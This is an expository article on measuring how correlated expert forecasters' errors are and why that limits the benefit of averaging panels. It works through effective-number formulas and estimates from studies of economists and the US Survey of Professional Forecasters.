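# Measured error correlations among expert forecasters and analysts

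## What does it mean for experts' errors to be correlated?

Experts' errors are correlated when the experts tend to miss in the same direction on the same questions. This matters because people who face an uncertain question often average several experts' answers. Central banks survey economists about next year's inflation, and researchers poll computer scientists about when AI will match human workers. The average tends to beat a typical member of the panel because one expert's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. When errors are correlated, they offset each other less, and a large panel may be hardly more accurate than a small one.

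Survey statisticians met the same problem long ago. Class notes from Carnegie Mellon University give a simple example in which a pollster estimates the share of a population over 65 by sampling married couples whose spouses are exactly the same age. The pollster talks to 2n people, but the effective sample size is only n because each person's age duplicates their spouse's. Experts rarely match each other this exactly, so the question is how far a panel's effective size falls below the number of experts on it.

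### A small example

A forecast is the value an expert gives for a quantity before the true value comes out. The error is the forecast minus the truth, so a positive error means the expert aimed too high. Imagine three economists who forecast inflation in four countries, in percent, with their errors in brackets:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 3 | 12 | 6 | 25 |
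| Expert A | 5 (+2) | 10 (−2) | 7 (+1) | 24 (−1) |
| Expert B | 4 (+1) | 11 (−1) | 8 (+2) | 23 (−2) |
| Expert C | 4 (+1) | 11 (−1) | 4 (−2) | 27 (+2) |

Accuracy is usually scored by the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. For Expert A that is (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, and B and C get the same score. The variance of a set of errors is their average squared distance from their mean. In general, the mean squared error equals the variance plus the square of the mean error. Here each expert's errors average zero, so the variance and the mean squared error are equal.

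The error correlation, written ρ, is the covariance of two experts' errors divided by the product of their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances). The covariance here is the average, across questions, of one expert's error times the other's. For A and B every product is 2, so ρ = 2/2.5 = 0.8. For A and C the products are 2, 2, −2 and −2, which average to zero, so ρ is zero.

Averaging A's forecasts with B's leaves errors of 1.5 points in every country and a mean squared error of 2.25, only a tenth lower than A's alone. Averaging A's forecasts with C's lowers the mean squared error to 1.25, half of A's alone. B and C are equally accurate, but C's forecasts are far more useful to someone who already has A's.

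Dependence between experts has to be looked for in their errors, because the forecasts alone don't show it. The judgement correlation, which compares two experts' forecasts without considering the true values, is 0.99 both for A and B and for A and C, because all three economists know that prices rise much faster in the fourth country than in the first. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) gives a similar example from volcanology. Every forecast of an eruption's volume in cubic metres will be large and every forecast of a lava dome's weekly growth in metres will be small, so the experts' forecasts will inevitably be correlated.

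If all three economists had added 3 points to every forecast, the correlations would still be 0.8 and zero, because the standard correlation formula subtracts each expert's mean error first. But every mean squared error, including that of any average of the forecasts, would rise by 9. Measured values of ρ differ by method partly because some studies count such a constant bias as part of the dependence and others don't.

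### Shared and private error

It helps to think of each expert's error on a question as a sum of two pieces:

error of expert i = shared error + private error of expert i

The shared error is the same for everyone who answers a given question. It may come from an event nobody could have foreseen or from a mistaken assumption all the experts hold, and the arithmetic is the same either way. The private error is specific to one expert and unrelated to anyone else's. It may come from a spreadsheet mistake or an unusual reading of the data.

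Now average N experts. The shared error appears in every forecast, so it appears at full size in the average. The private errors are independent of each other, so they partly cancel, and the variance of their average is one Nth of the variance of a single one:

variance of the average's error = shared variance + private variance / N

If the shared and private variances are both 2, a single expert has an error variance of 4 and a typical miss of 2 points. Averaging ten experts reduces the variance to 2.2, and averaging a hundred reduces it to 2.02, a typical miss of 1.42 points. The variance cannot fall below 2, however many experts are averaged.

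Two experts' errors have only the shared piece in common, so their covariance is the shared variance. The error correlation ρ is the shared variance divided by the total variance of each expert's error, which is 2/4 = 0.5 in the example.

### The variance of a panel's average

The same result follows without splitting the errors at all. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive it under equicorrelation, the simplifying assumption that all experts have the same error variance σ² and that every pair has the same correlation ρ. The error of the average is the sum of N errors divided by N. Squaring that sum produces N terms in which an expert's error meets itself, each with an expected value of σ². It also produces N(N−1) terms in which one expert's error meets another's, each with an expected value of ρσ². Add them up and divide by N²:

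variance of the average's error = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N−1)ρ] / N

The variance of the average error of N experts is σ²/N when ρ = 0, as for independent errors, and σ² when ρ = 1, whatever the size of the panel. For values of ρ in between, it falls towards the shared variance, ρσ², as the panel grows.

Negatively correlated errors would be even better than independent ones, because they would systematically cancel. But errors can't be strongly negatively correlated across a large panel, because if A errs opposite to B and B opposite to C, then A and C tend to err alike. If every pair of N experts has the same correlation, it cannot be below −1/(N−1), which is about −0.01 for a hundred experts. Diebold and colleagues hold that economists' errors are always positively correlated because their information overlaps.

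Under the same formula, a panel of N experts delivers a share of 1 − 1/N of the improvement over a single expert that an infinitely large panel would bring. Five experts therefore deliver 80% of it and ten deliver 90%, whatever the value of ρ. The correlation affects how large the total improvement can be. Diebold and colleagues put the gain from adding an eleventh expert at 1.8% of the gain from adding a second. They caution that these figures are averages over all possible panels of a given size, and that the best and worst small panels can differ a good deal, so a larger panel still offers some protection against an unlucky draw.

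### The effective number of experts

A variance in squared percentage points means little to most people. It is easier to ask how many independent experts, each as accurate as the real ones, would give an equally accurate average. Independent experts numbering n have an average with variance σ²/n. Set that equal to the variance above, and σ² cancels:

effective number = N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

As the number of experts N grows, the equivalent number of independent experts rises toward a limit of 1/ρ. At an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, ten experts are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones and a hundred to 2.0. Even at ρ = 0.1, a hundred experts are equivalent to 9.2.

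| Error correlation ρ | 5 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The middle of the table is not an exotic case. Diebold and colleagues treat a ρ of around 0.5 as realistic for economists.

The classic statement of this result is Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). They modelled a decision-maker who receives estimates from several sources whose errors have a joint distribution, chiefly the normal (bell-shaped) one. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision tend to be "remarkably low". A decision-maker can get as close to the truth as desired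 by consulting enough independent sources, but when the sources are dependent, the value of each additional opinion falls quickly, and even an endless supply of them can be worth much less than knowing the answer.

The variance formula is slightly older. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, traces it to Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, extended the idea by showing that m dependent experts are worth k independent ones, where k is at most m, though in some cases he could only place bounds on k.

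### How much rests on the simplifying assumption?

No real panel is exactly equicorrelated, because some experts are better than others and some pairs share a method or an employer. Diebold and colleagues formally tested the assumption on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll of about 40 economists, and rejected it for both growth and inflation.

The same paper proves that the variance formula holds for any pattern of variances and correlations, if σ² is the average of the experts' error variances and ρ is the average covariance between pairs divided by that σ². The proof assumes only that the errors average zero and have stable variances and covariances, so they need not be normally distributed. An effective number calculated from an average ρ is therefore a fair description of a simple average, even when error variances and correlations differ across the panel.

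The claim that no weighting beats a simple average does depend on equicorrelation. It holds if all experts are equally accurate and every pair's errors are equally correlated. If the experts differ, other weights can in principle do better, sometimes implausibly so. Suppose B's error is always exactly twice A's. Their errors are perfectly correlated, yet doubling A's forecast and subtracting B's gives the truth every time. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, warn that Clemen and Winkler's algebra gives bizarre results near this extreme, where one expert's error can almost be calculated from the others'. In practice, nobody knows experts' error patterns well enough to exploit them this way. For ordinary cases, Morrison and Schmittlein accept the original conclusion that an additional correlated expert usually adds very little.

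### Why close agreement is not evidence of independence

Close agreement within a panel should not reassure anyone much, because its members may share the same error. The panel's dispersion is the variance of its forecasts around their own average. Shared error moves every forecast by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the dispersion. Dispersion reflects only private error, and in a large panel it is about (1−ρ)σ².

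Two panels of a hundred experts can both have a dispersion of about 1 while their averages differ greatly in accuracy. If σ² is 1 and the errors are independent, the average has a mean squared error of 0.01. If σ² is 10 and ρ is 0.9, the average has a mean squared error of 9.01. Someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell the two panels apart, although the second panel's mean squared error is about 900 times as large.

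Experts can also come to agree by talking to each other. In an example from Fernandes, three experts start with forecasts of 1, 5 and 3. The expert in the middle of the network, who forecast 5, sees both of the other forecasts, but the other two see only the middle expert's. Each expert then reports the average of their own forecast and those they have seen, so the forecasts become 3, 3 and 4. The dispersion falls by more than nine tenths, although the panel as a whole has no new information. The panel's average also rises from 3 to 3⅓, because the middle expert's original forecast now counts more than once.

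Cooke examined 40 panels, with 698 experts in all, who had answered questions with known true values, and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. One of his tests looked at whether experts' uncertainty ranges caught or missed the truth on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges did. Experts who matched their colleagues in this way were the better ones in panels that were accurate on the whole, but the worse ones in inaccurate panels. A decision-maker does not know beforehand which kind of panel they have, so they cannot treat agreement alone as a sign of accuracy.

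### Why the effective number is not a measure of accuracy

The effective number does not measure how accurate the experts are, because σ² cancels out of it. A hundred experts with σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5 have an effective number of 2.0, and their average has a mean squared error of about 0.5. Ten independent experts with σ² = 25 have an effective number of 10, but their average has a mean squared error of 2.5, about five times as large.

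The effective number can fall even as the experts improve. In the earlier panel, shared and private variance were both 2. If better training halves the private variance to 1, every expert becomes more accurate, and so does the average. But a larger part of the remaining error is shared, so ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the ceiling drops from 2 experts to 1.5. A low effective number therefore means that consulting more people of the same kind would not help much and that the average can be little better than one member of the panel, not that the panel is ignorant.

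Cooke goes further and advises forecasters to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". In his 40 panels, averaging the experts' central estimates was barely better than picking an expert at random. Picking the expert whose uncertainty ranges had the best record in each panel cut the average relative error from more than 23,000 times the true value to about 6 times. The comparison favors the chosen experts, since the same questions were used to select and score them. A few very large errors also account for most of the 23,000 figure. Cooke found that the running average of experts' relative errors never stabilized as he added more forecasts. The variance formula assumes a stable variance, so it is also less reliable for errors this erratic.

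## How is error correlation measured, and what does each measure miss?

The three economists in the earlier example answered the same four questions in the same units, and none of them was biased on average. In real panels, forecasters skip rounds, some questions may be in cubic metres and others in percentages, and some experts give a range where others give a single number. Researchers have therefore measured error correlation in at least five ways, and the same panel can score 0.46 on one measure and 0.75 on another.

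### The ordinary correlation of two experts' errors

Researchers usually measure error correlation with the formula from the earlier example, which subtracts each expert's mean error before comparing what remains. For a whole panel, they apply the formula to every pair of experts and average the results.

Clemen and Winkler (1986), in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, measured the correlations between the forecast errors of four econometric models, which are systems of equations for forecasting the economy. The models forecast the growth of US gross national product, before and after adjusting for inflation, one to four quarters ahead. Each had 45 or 46 forecasts from 1971 to 1982. The 48 correlations, one for each combination of model pair, variable and horizon, ranged from 0.82 to 0.96.

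A correlation estimated from few questions is imprecise. The panels in Cooke's collection answered an average of 14 questions with known true values. If errors are normally distributed, an observed correlation of 0.5 over 14 questions is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to 0.8. Averaging over many pairs of experts reduces this uncertainty less than the number of pairs suggests, because every pair answered the same questions. A panel of 11 has 55 pairs, but one unusual outcome affects all of them.

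Clemen and Winkler had this problem when they used estimated variances and correlations to weight the models. In one case, with weights based on only five quarters, the models forecast growth of between 3.3% and 8.5%, but the weights ranged from −2.4 to 3.4 and produced a combined forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. Even with weights based on 20 quarters, the simple average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower than the weighted forecast's, averaged over the eight series. An average correlation for a panel is more reliable than the figure for any one pair.

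### Keeping shared bias in

Suppose Expert A's errors on four questions are 3, 1, 3 and 1, and Expert B's are 3, 3, 1 and 1. Both experts' estimates are 2 too high on average. Subtracting 2 from each error leaves 1, −1, 1 and −1 for A and 1, 1, −1 and −1 for B. Multiplying these question by question gives 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero, so the ordinary correlation is 0 despite this shared bias.

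The uncentred correlation is calculated from the raw errors, without subtracting each expert's mean error. The products of the raw errors are 9, 3, 3 and 1, which average 4. Each expert has a mean squared error of 5, so the uncentred correlation is 4/5 = 0.8.

The average of the two forecasts misses by 3, 2, 2 and 1. Its mean squared error is 4.5, only a tenth lower than either expert's, which is what the variance formula gives for ρ = 0.8. An analyst who used the ordinary correlation of 0 would have expected averaging to halve the error. Subtracting 2 from every forecast first would reduce each expert's mean squared error to 1, and averaging would then halve it to 0.5.

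If two experts have the same error variance s², the same bias b and an ordinary correlation of ρ, then:

uncentred correlation = (ρs² + b²) / (s² + b²)

If two experts share a bias but their errors are otherwise independent, their uncentred correlation reaches 0.5 once the bias is as large as the standard deviation of their errors. Opposite biases lower the correlation. If A's forecasts average 2 too high and B's average 2 too low, the biases cancel when the forecasts are averaged, and the uncentred correlation can be strongly negative.

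The choice between the centred and uncentred figures depends on whether anyone can remove the bias. Removing it requires a record on similar questions and some reason to think the past bias will continue. Without such a record, the uncentred figure is the relevant one. Clemen and Winkler corrected each model for its average error, and the combined forecasts came out slightly worse. There was little bias to remove, since none of the 32 average errors differed significantly from zero.

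The ordinary correlation has another weakness when the questions are unrelated to each other, because whether an error is too high or too low depends partly on how the question is worded. If a question asked what share of patients will survive instead of what share will die, a forecast that was too high would become one that was too low. Reversing the last two questions in the example in this way changes A's errors to 3, 1, −3, −1 and B's to 3, 3, −1, −1. The ordinary correlation rises from 0 to 0.89, even though the forecasters' beliefs are the same. The uncentred correlation stays at 0.8, because the two minus signs cancel in each product. This problem doesn't arise for a series such as quarterly inflation, where "too high" means the same thing every time.

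### Comparing a group's average with one person's forecast

Researchers can also infer error correlation from how much averaging reduces error. Diebold and colleagues took a group of k forecasters, averaged their errors in each quarter and calculated the mean squared error of that average. They repeated this for many groups of the same size and divided the typical result by the typical result for a single forecaster. Forty forecasters can form more than 100 billion groups of 20, so the study used 30,000 random groups for each size.

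Their theorem gives the outcome without any drawing:

squared error of a k-person average / squared error of one person = [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k

ρ is again the average covariance between pairs divided by the average variance. The earlier derivation for a whole panel also holds for smaller groups because every forecaster belongs to the same number of groups, and so does every pair. Across all groups, individual squared errors therefore average to the panel's average variance, and products of two forecasters' errors average to its average covariance. This is why the simple model fitted nearly perfectly even though the forecasters differed in accuracy and some pairs were more correlated than others.

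Solving the formula for ρ gives ρ = (k × ratio − 1)/(k − 1). For A and B above, the ratio is 4.5/5 = 0.9, so ρ = 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which matches the uncentred correlation. Diebold and colleagues state the theorem for errors that average zero, but note that it also holds exactly in finite data if plain averages of squares and products replace the variances and covariances. These averages are taken without subtracting the mean error, so ρ includes shared bias.

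Differences in accuracy between experts lower this measure, even when the pairwise correlations are the same. Suppose three experts' errors have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, and every pair has an ordinary correlation of 0.5. The average covariance is 0.83 and the average variance is 2, so their ratio, ρ, is 0.42. It is below 0.5 because averaging also protects against having picked the worst expert. This is the right figure for predicting what averaging will achieve with a randomly drawn group, but it makes the errors look more independent than those of equally accurate experts with the same pairwise correlations.

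The exact version also requires everyone to answer every question. Participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters stayed for 15 quarters on average, and some for only one, so Diebold and colleagues drew a new group each quarter from that quarter's participants. The resulting values, about 0.6 for inflation and 0.8 for growth, describe a typical group of a given size rather than a fixed set of people.

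### Scoring only whether each expert was too high or too low

On one question in Cooke's data, the panel's average was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. That question would almost entirely determine any correlation of raw errors that included it. Cooke avoids this by recording only the direction of each error. An expert's median is the value they think the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall below. The expert scores −1 if their median was above the truth and 1 otherwise.

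Two experts' net agreement is the share of questions on which their signs match minus the share on which they differ. Cooke gives the example of a panel on carbon dioxide emissions, in which ten experts answered 11 questions with known true values. Comparing one expert with the other nine on each question gives 99 comparisons. That expert's signs matched in 65 and differed in 34, for a net agreement of 31/99, or 0.31.

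This number is on a different scale from ρ. If two experts' errors are jointly normal and unbiased, then:

sign correlation = (2/π) arcsin ρ

If the errors of forecasters A and B are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation ρ, the correlation between their signs is (2/π) arcsin ρ. With both errors scaled to a standard deviation of 1, A's error can be written as x and B's as ρx + √(1−ρ²)·y, where x and y are independent standard normal variables. The point (x, y) is then equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. A's error changes sign across one line through the origin and B's across another, and the lines meet at an angle θ whose cosine is ρ. The signs differ only in two wedges between the lines, which take up 2θ of the full 2π. So they differ with probability θ/π, and the sign correlation is 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin ρ. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so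 the signs differ a third of the time.

| Error correlation ρ | Both experts on the same side of the truth | Sign correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 0.71 |

The net agreement of 0.31 in the emissions panel would correspond to a ρ of about 0.47. Treating 0.31 as an ordinary correlation would understate the dependence by a third.

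The conversion fails when experts tend to err in the same direction. Cooke shows that if independent experts each have a probability p of being too low, their expected net agreement is (2p−1)². With p = 0.8, this is 0.36, which the conversion would turn into ρ = 0.54. But the ordinary correlation of these experts' errors is zero. The uncentred correlation, which is meant to include shared bias, is also below 0.54, at 0.41 if the errors are normal.

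Estimating the error correlation from the signs of the errors also fails when large shared misses are rare. Suppose two experts have independent errors with a variance of 1 on 19 questions out of 20, and on the twentieth they both miss by 10 in the same direction, with either direction equally likely. The sign correlation is 0.05, which converts to a ρ of 0.08. The actual error correlation is 0.84, because most of the squared error comes from the rare shared misses. A financial crisis in a long run of quiet quarters would have a similar effect.

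### Where the truth fell in each expert's range

Experts in structured elicitations usually give a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for each quantity. This allows a finer score than whether the estimate was too high or too low. Cooke records the percentile of the expert's distribution at which the truth fell, interpolating between the stated values, and then correlates these percentiles across questions.

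Suppose one expert gives 10, 20 and 50 as the three values, another gives 15, 30 and 40, and the truth is 35. That is halfway between each expert's median and 95th percentile, so simple interpolation puts the truth at percentile 72.5 for both. Their medians missed by 15 and 5, but the experts missed by the same amount relative to their stated uncertainty. Percentiles have no units, so questions about volcanoes and questions about dollars can go into the same calculation.

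The result, however, depends on how well the experts judge their own uncertainty. If their errors are normal and unbiased and their ranges have the right width, the percentile correlation is (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2), which is 0.48 when ρ = 0.5. If the ranges are far too narrow, the truth nearly always falls outside them, so the percentiles cluster near 0 and 100 and the measure becomes a sign correlation, which is 0.33 for the same ρ. A percentile correlation of 0.39, the mean across Cooke's panels, could therefore come from a ρ of about 0.41 to 0.58, depending on how overconfident the experts were.

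The next table applies all five measures to an imaginary pair of equally accurate experts whose errors are normally distributed. In the last column, both experts also unknowingly overestimate by one standard deviation on average.

| Measure | No bias | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation of errors | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uncentred correlation | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Squared error of the average, relative to one expert | 0.75 | 0.88 |
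| Net agreement of signs | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of percentiles | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The ordinary and percentile correlations barely reflect the bias, because both calculations subtract a mean. When a study reports one of them, the panel's average forecast may therefore be much less accurate than the correlation suggests.

### Judgement correlations mistaken for error correlations

Some published correlations don't describe errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) list correlations between experts from four fields: a mean of 0.60 for staff who forecast *Time* magazine's advertising, 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine. They conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile. But the economic range does compare errors, because it is the one Clemen and Winkler calculated, and its "experts"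 are four econometric models.

The *Time* figure is a judgement correlation, since Broomell and Budescu define inter-judge correlation as the correlation between two people's numerical estimates. It is based on *Aggregating Subjective Forecasts* (Ashton and Ashton, 1985), in which thirteen managers and sales staff from other magazines from *Time*'s publisher forecast how many advertising pages *Time* had sold in a year. They forecast 42 cases from 1965 to 1978, in random order and without knowing the year. For each case they saw the same five facts, such as the pages sold that quarter and the pages advertisers had already committed to for the year.

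Ashton and Ashton also reported the accuracy of groups of every size, which allows a rough estimate of the error correlation. The average error was 10.5% of the true value for one person, 8.9% for two and 7.2% for all 13. Squaring the ratio of the 13-person error to the one-person error gives 0.47, which implies a ρ of about 0.42. This is only an approximation, because the theorem concerns squared errors and these are absolute. Individuals' average errors ranged from 3.9% to 20.2%, and allowing for these differences lowers the estimate to about 0.35. A ρ of 0.35 to 0.42 makes the 13 staff equivalent to between 2.1 and 2.5 independent forecasters, compared with 1.6 at a ρ of 0.60.

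The two kinds of correlation are not very different here, but they can be. Suppose the truth has a variance of 9 across questions, and each expert reports it with an independent error of variance 1. The judgement correlation is 9/10 = 0.9, and the error correlation is zero. Now suppose the experts know only the long-run average, and each reports it with independent noise of variance 1. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because they all miss the same variation in the truth. A judgement correlation alone therefore doesn't give even a rough lower or upper limit on the error correlation.

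A high correlation between experts' judgements can simply mean that the experts are accurate. Broomell and Budescu show that if two experts' forecasts each have a correlation of v with the truth, their correlation with each other must be at least 2v² − 1, which is 0.62 when v = 0.9. They doubt that accuracy alone explains the agreement seen in practice, because in every case they modelled, the correlation was at least halfway from this minimum to 1.

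The judgement correlation does have a proper use. Broomell and Budescu describe a formula by Hogarth (1978) for how strongly the average of k experts correlates with the truth:

correlation of the average with the truth = v√k / √[1 + (k−1)r]

Here r is the mean judgement correlation. The denominator resembles part of the effective-number formula, and Broomell and Budescu call the two formulas essentially equivalent, but that is true only if r and ρ are equal. Averaging ten of the experts with independent errors from the example above raises the correlation with the truth only from 0.95 to 0.99, because it was already close to its maximum, but it cuts mean squared error by nine tenths. Putting the judgement correlation of 0.9 into the effective-number formula would give an effective number of 1.1 for these ten experts instead of 10.

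The sports and medical ranges are less clear, because Broomell and Budescu don't specify whether they compare the experts' judgements or their errors. They credit the sports range to an experiment by Winkler (1971). The medical range comes from Winkler and Poses's *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit* (1993), which studied the survival probabilities that four types of physician gave for newly admitted patients. If the medical range of 0.76 to 0.79 is a correlation between judgements, it may show little more than that physicians agree on which patients are sickest.

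Even if the medical range does describe error correlations, it is hard to interpret, because the outcome of a yes-or-no question is partly chance. Suppose each patient in a group has a 70% chance of surviving, and two physicians estimate that chance with small independent errors, typically of 10 percentage points. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the chance outcome adds a shared variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to both physicians' errors, while their private errors add only 0.01 each. Their error correlation is 0.21/0.22, or 0.95, even though they made independent mistakes in estimating the chance of survival. Winkler and Poses found all four groups of physicians reasonably well calibrated, meaning that patients survived about as often as the physicians' probabilities implied. Neither the sports nor the medical range is a safe estimate of how far experts share mistakes.

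### Changes in ρ that have nothing to do with shared thinking

In the earlier example of better training, ρ rose from 0.50 to 0.67 only because the experts' private error shrank. Conversely, a survey full of typing mistakes and hasty answers will have a lower ρ than a careful one, but this doesn't mean its respondents think more independently.

Errors in the official figures, by contrast, raise the measured correlation, because each one enters every expert's error in full and looks like shared error. Diebold and colleagues scored forecasts made since 1968 against the growth and inflation figures as of December 2023, so any revision made to the statistics by then counts as an error shared by all forecasters. In a panel whose shared and private error variances are both 2, revisions with a variance of 1 would raise ρ from 0.50 to 0.60.

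Studies could avoid much of this confusion by reporting the average covariance next to ρ. In the training example, the covariance stays at 2, which shows that the experts share no more error than before.

### Common shock or shared bias?

Ten economists may all forecast inflation too low because a war pushed up oil prices after they answered (a common shock) or because they all trusted the same faulty model (a shared bias). Both are shared error, so ρ cannot be used to distinguish them. The distinction matters for improving forecasts because a different model might have removed the bias, but no choice of experts would have removed the error caused by the shock.

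The gap between the uncentred and the ordinary correlation measures the share of bias only if the bias is constant. Economists who all underestimate how quickly inflation changes will forecast too low when it rises and too high when it falls. Their mean error can be zero, in which case the ordinary correlation includes all of this shared bias.

A run of bad luck can also look like a constant bias. In the model Diebold and colleagues use to motivate equicorrelation, part of one quarter's shared error carries over into the next. If most of it carries over, forecasters can be wrong in the same direction for years without any faulty assumption. Bad luck and bias are hard to tell apart. Clemen and Winkler's four models, for example, all overestimated real growth a year ahead, by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points on average. Because their errors at that horizon had correlations of 0.90 to 0.93, the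 four models together provide little more evidence of a shared bias than one would alone. None of the four averages was significantly different from zero, even after more than a decade of quarterly forecasts.

Better evidence comes from testing whether information available at the time would have predicted the error, since nothing known beforehand can predict a true common shock. Ashton and Ashton built a statistical model that used the same five facts their 13 forecasters had seen. The model's average error was 4.2% on the last 12 cases. Over all 42 cases, the average error was 7.2% for the simple average of the staff's forecasts and 5.5% for the best weighted average. The comparison is loose, because the cases differ and the model was fitted to past sales totals, which were not among the five facts the staff received. Still, with a ρ of about 0.42, about nine tenths of the squared error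 in a 13-person average is shared, so at least part of these forecasters' shared error was probably avoidable.

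## How correlated are the errors of economic forecasters and company analysts?

The errors of professional economic forecasters are highly correlated. For the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, Diebold and colleagues put ρ at 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and at 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At those values, the survey's roughly 40 participants are equivalent to fewer than two independent forecasters. ρ is harder to estimate for company analysts, because the simple way to calculate it from their published forecasts gives erratic results for any one company.

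The survey estimates cover 219 quarters, from late 1968 to mid-2023, and forecasts one to four quarters ahead. Growth is the quarterly change in real GDP. Inflation is the quarterly change in the GDP deflator, a price index for everything the economy produces. Both are expressed as annual rates. The brackets contain standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance.

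| | 1 quarter ahead | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth:** ρ | 0.801 (0.036) | 0.843 (0.028) | 0.842 (0.028) | 0.831 (0.030) |
| Squared error of a 5-person average, relative to one person | 84% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Effective number of 40 forecasters | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| **Inflation:** ρ | 0.580 (0.082) | 0.644 (0.068) | 0.650 (0.066) | 0.630 (0.071) |
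| Squared error of a 5-person average, relative to one person | 66% | 72% | 72% | 70% |
| Effective number of 40 forecasters | 1.69 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.56 |

One quarter ahead, a single forecaster typically misses growth by 4.3 percentage points (the root mean squared error), and the average forecast of 40 forecasters misses it by 3.9. For inflation, averaging 40 forecasts reduces the typical miss from 1.9 points to 1.5. Averaging five forecasts cuts the squared error for inflation by 34%, and adding ten more raises the reduction to only 39%.

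The inflation estimates are fairly uncertain. Two standard errors on either side of 0.580 give a range of 0.42 to 0.74, which would make 40 forecasters equivalent to anywhere from 1.3 to 2.3 independent ones.

The standard errors for growth look too small. All the forecasters face the same surprises, so the number of quarters limits precision. Even if the errors were normal and independent from quarter to quarter, 219 quarters would leave the average squared error uncertain by about 8%, but Diebold and colleagues report a standard error of only 3%. They used 1,000 bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the data, and these may not fully reflect how much the result depends on which quarters are in the sample.

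The pandemic illustrates how much that luck could matter. In 2020, US output fell at an annual rate of about 30% in one quarter and rebounded at a similar rate in the next. The shared variance of one-quarter-ahead growth forecasts is ρσ², or 14.9 in squared percentage points. If every forecaster had missed by 30 points in each of those two quarters, they would account for 8.2 of the 14.9, and ρ without them would be 0.64 instead of 0.80. The real misses were not exactly like this, and Diebold and colleagues give no separate figures for the pandemic. They suggest that future work should let ρ change over time, since it may rise in recessions.

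### Why is ρ higher for growth than for inflation?

Diebold and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how economists forecast growth and inflation. Simple equations that extrapolate from the last few quarters are hard to beat for short-term US growth, so growth forecasts tend to be alike. Inflation is harder to model, so forecasters use a wider range of models and disagree more, which makes averaging their forecasts more useful.

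Their own estimates suggest that, in percentage points, forecasters disagree more about growth than about inflation. One quarter ahead, the dispersion implied by ρ and σ² is 3.7 for growth and 1.5 for inflation. Growth still has the higher ρ because its shared variance is seven times as large, at 14.9 against 2.1. Inflation forecasts are more diverse only relative to the size of their errors. The gap in ρ may therefore result as much from how sharply growth jumps from quarter to quarter as from how economists forecast it.

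Unequal skill also lowers the figure for inflation. Diebold and colleagues compared ten forecasters with complete records from 2010 to 2019. For growth, every covariance between two forecasters' errors and all but two of the error variances were within 10% of their respective medians. For inflation, several differed from the median by more than 30%, and the least accurate forecaster's error variance was about three times the median. The study formally rejected strict equicorrelation for both variables, but it is a decent approximation for growth, though a poor one for inflation.

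A single forecaster that inaccurate can noticeably lower ρ. If nine forecasters have an error variance of 1 and every pair has a covariance of 0.7, adding a tenth with a variance of 3.1 and the same covariance with the others lowers ρ from 0.7 to 0.58 and makes the average forecast slightly less accurate.

### The same survey in the 1970s

In the survey's first decade, the gap between growth and inflation was much smaller. Zarnowitz (1992), in *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts*, studied 79 people and firms who had answered at least 12 of the first 42 rounds, between 1968 and 1979. He divided each forecaster's root mean squared error by that of the group's average forecast over the same rounds. Across six variables and five horizons, the average ratios ranged from 1.06 to 1.43, and most were about 1.1.

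Zarnowitz did not calculate ρ, but his results allow a rough estimate. Squaring the ratios compares one forecaster's squared error with the group's, and the formula for averaging then gives ρ. With his average of 43 participants per round, the values are:

| Quarter forecast | Growth | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 1 quarter ahead | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
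| 2 quarters ahead | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 3 quarters ahead | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 4 quarters ahead | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The inflation values beyond the current quarter are higher than those Diebold and colleagues found for the whole period since 1968. The reason may be the 1970s, when the combination of high inflation and recession surprised forecasters. However, the two sets of estimates are not strictly comparable, because Zarnowitz left out occasional participants, who may make more private errors, and scored the forecasts against earlier versions of the official statistics.

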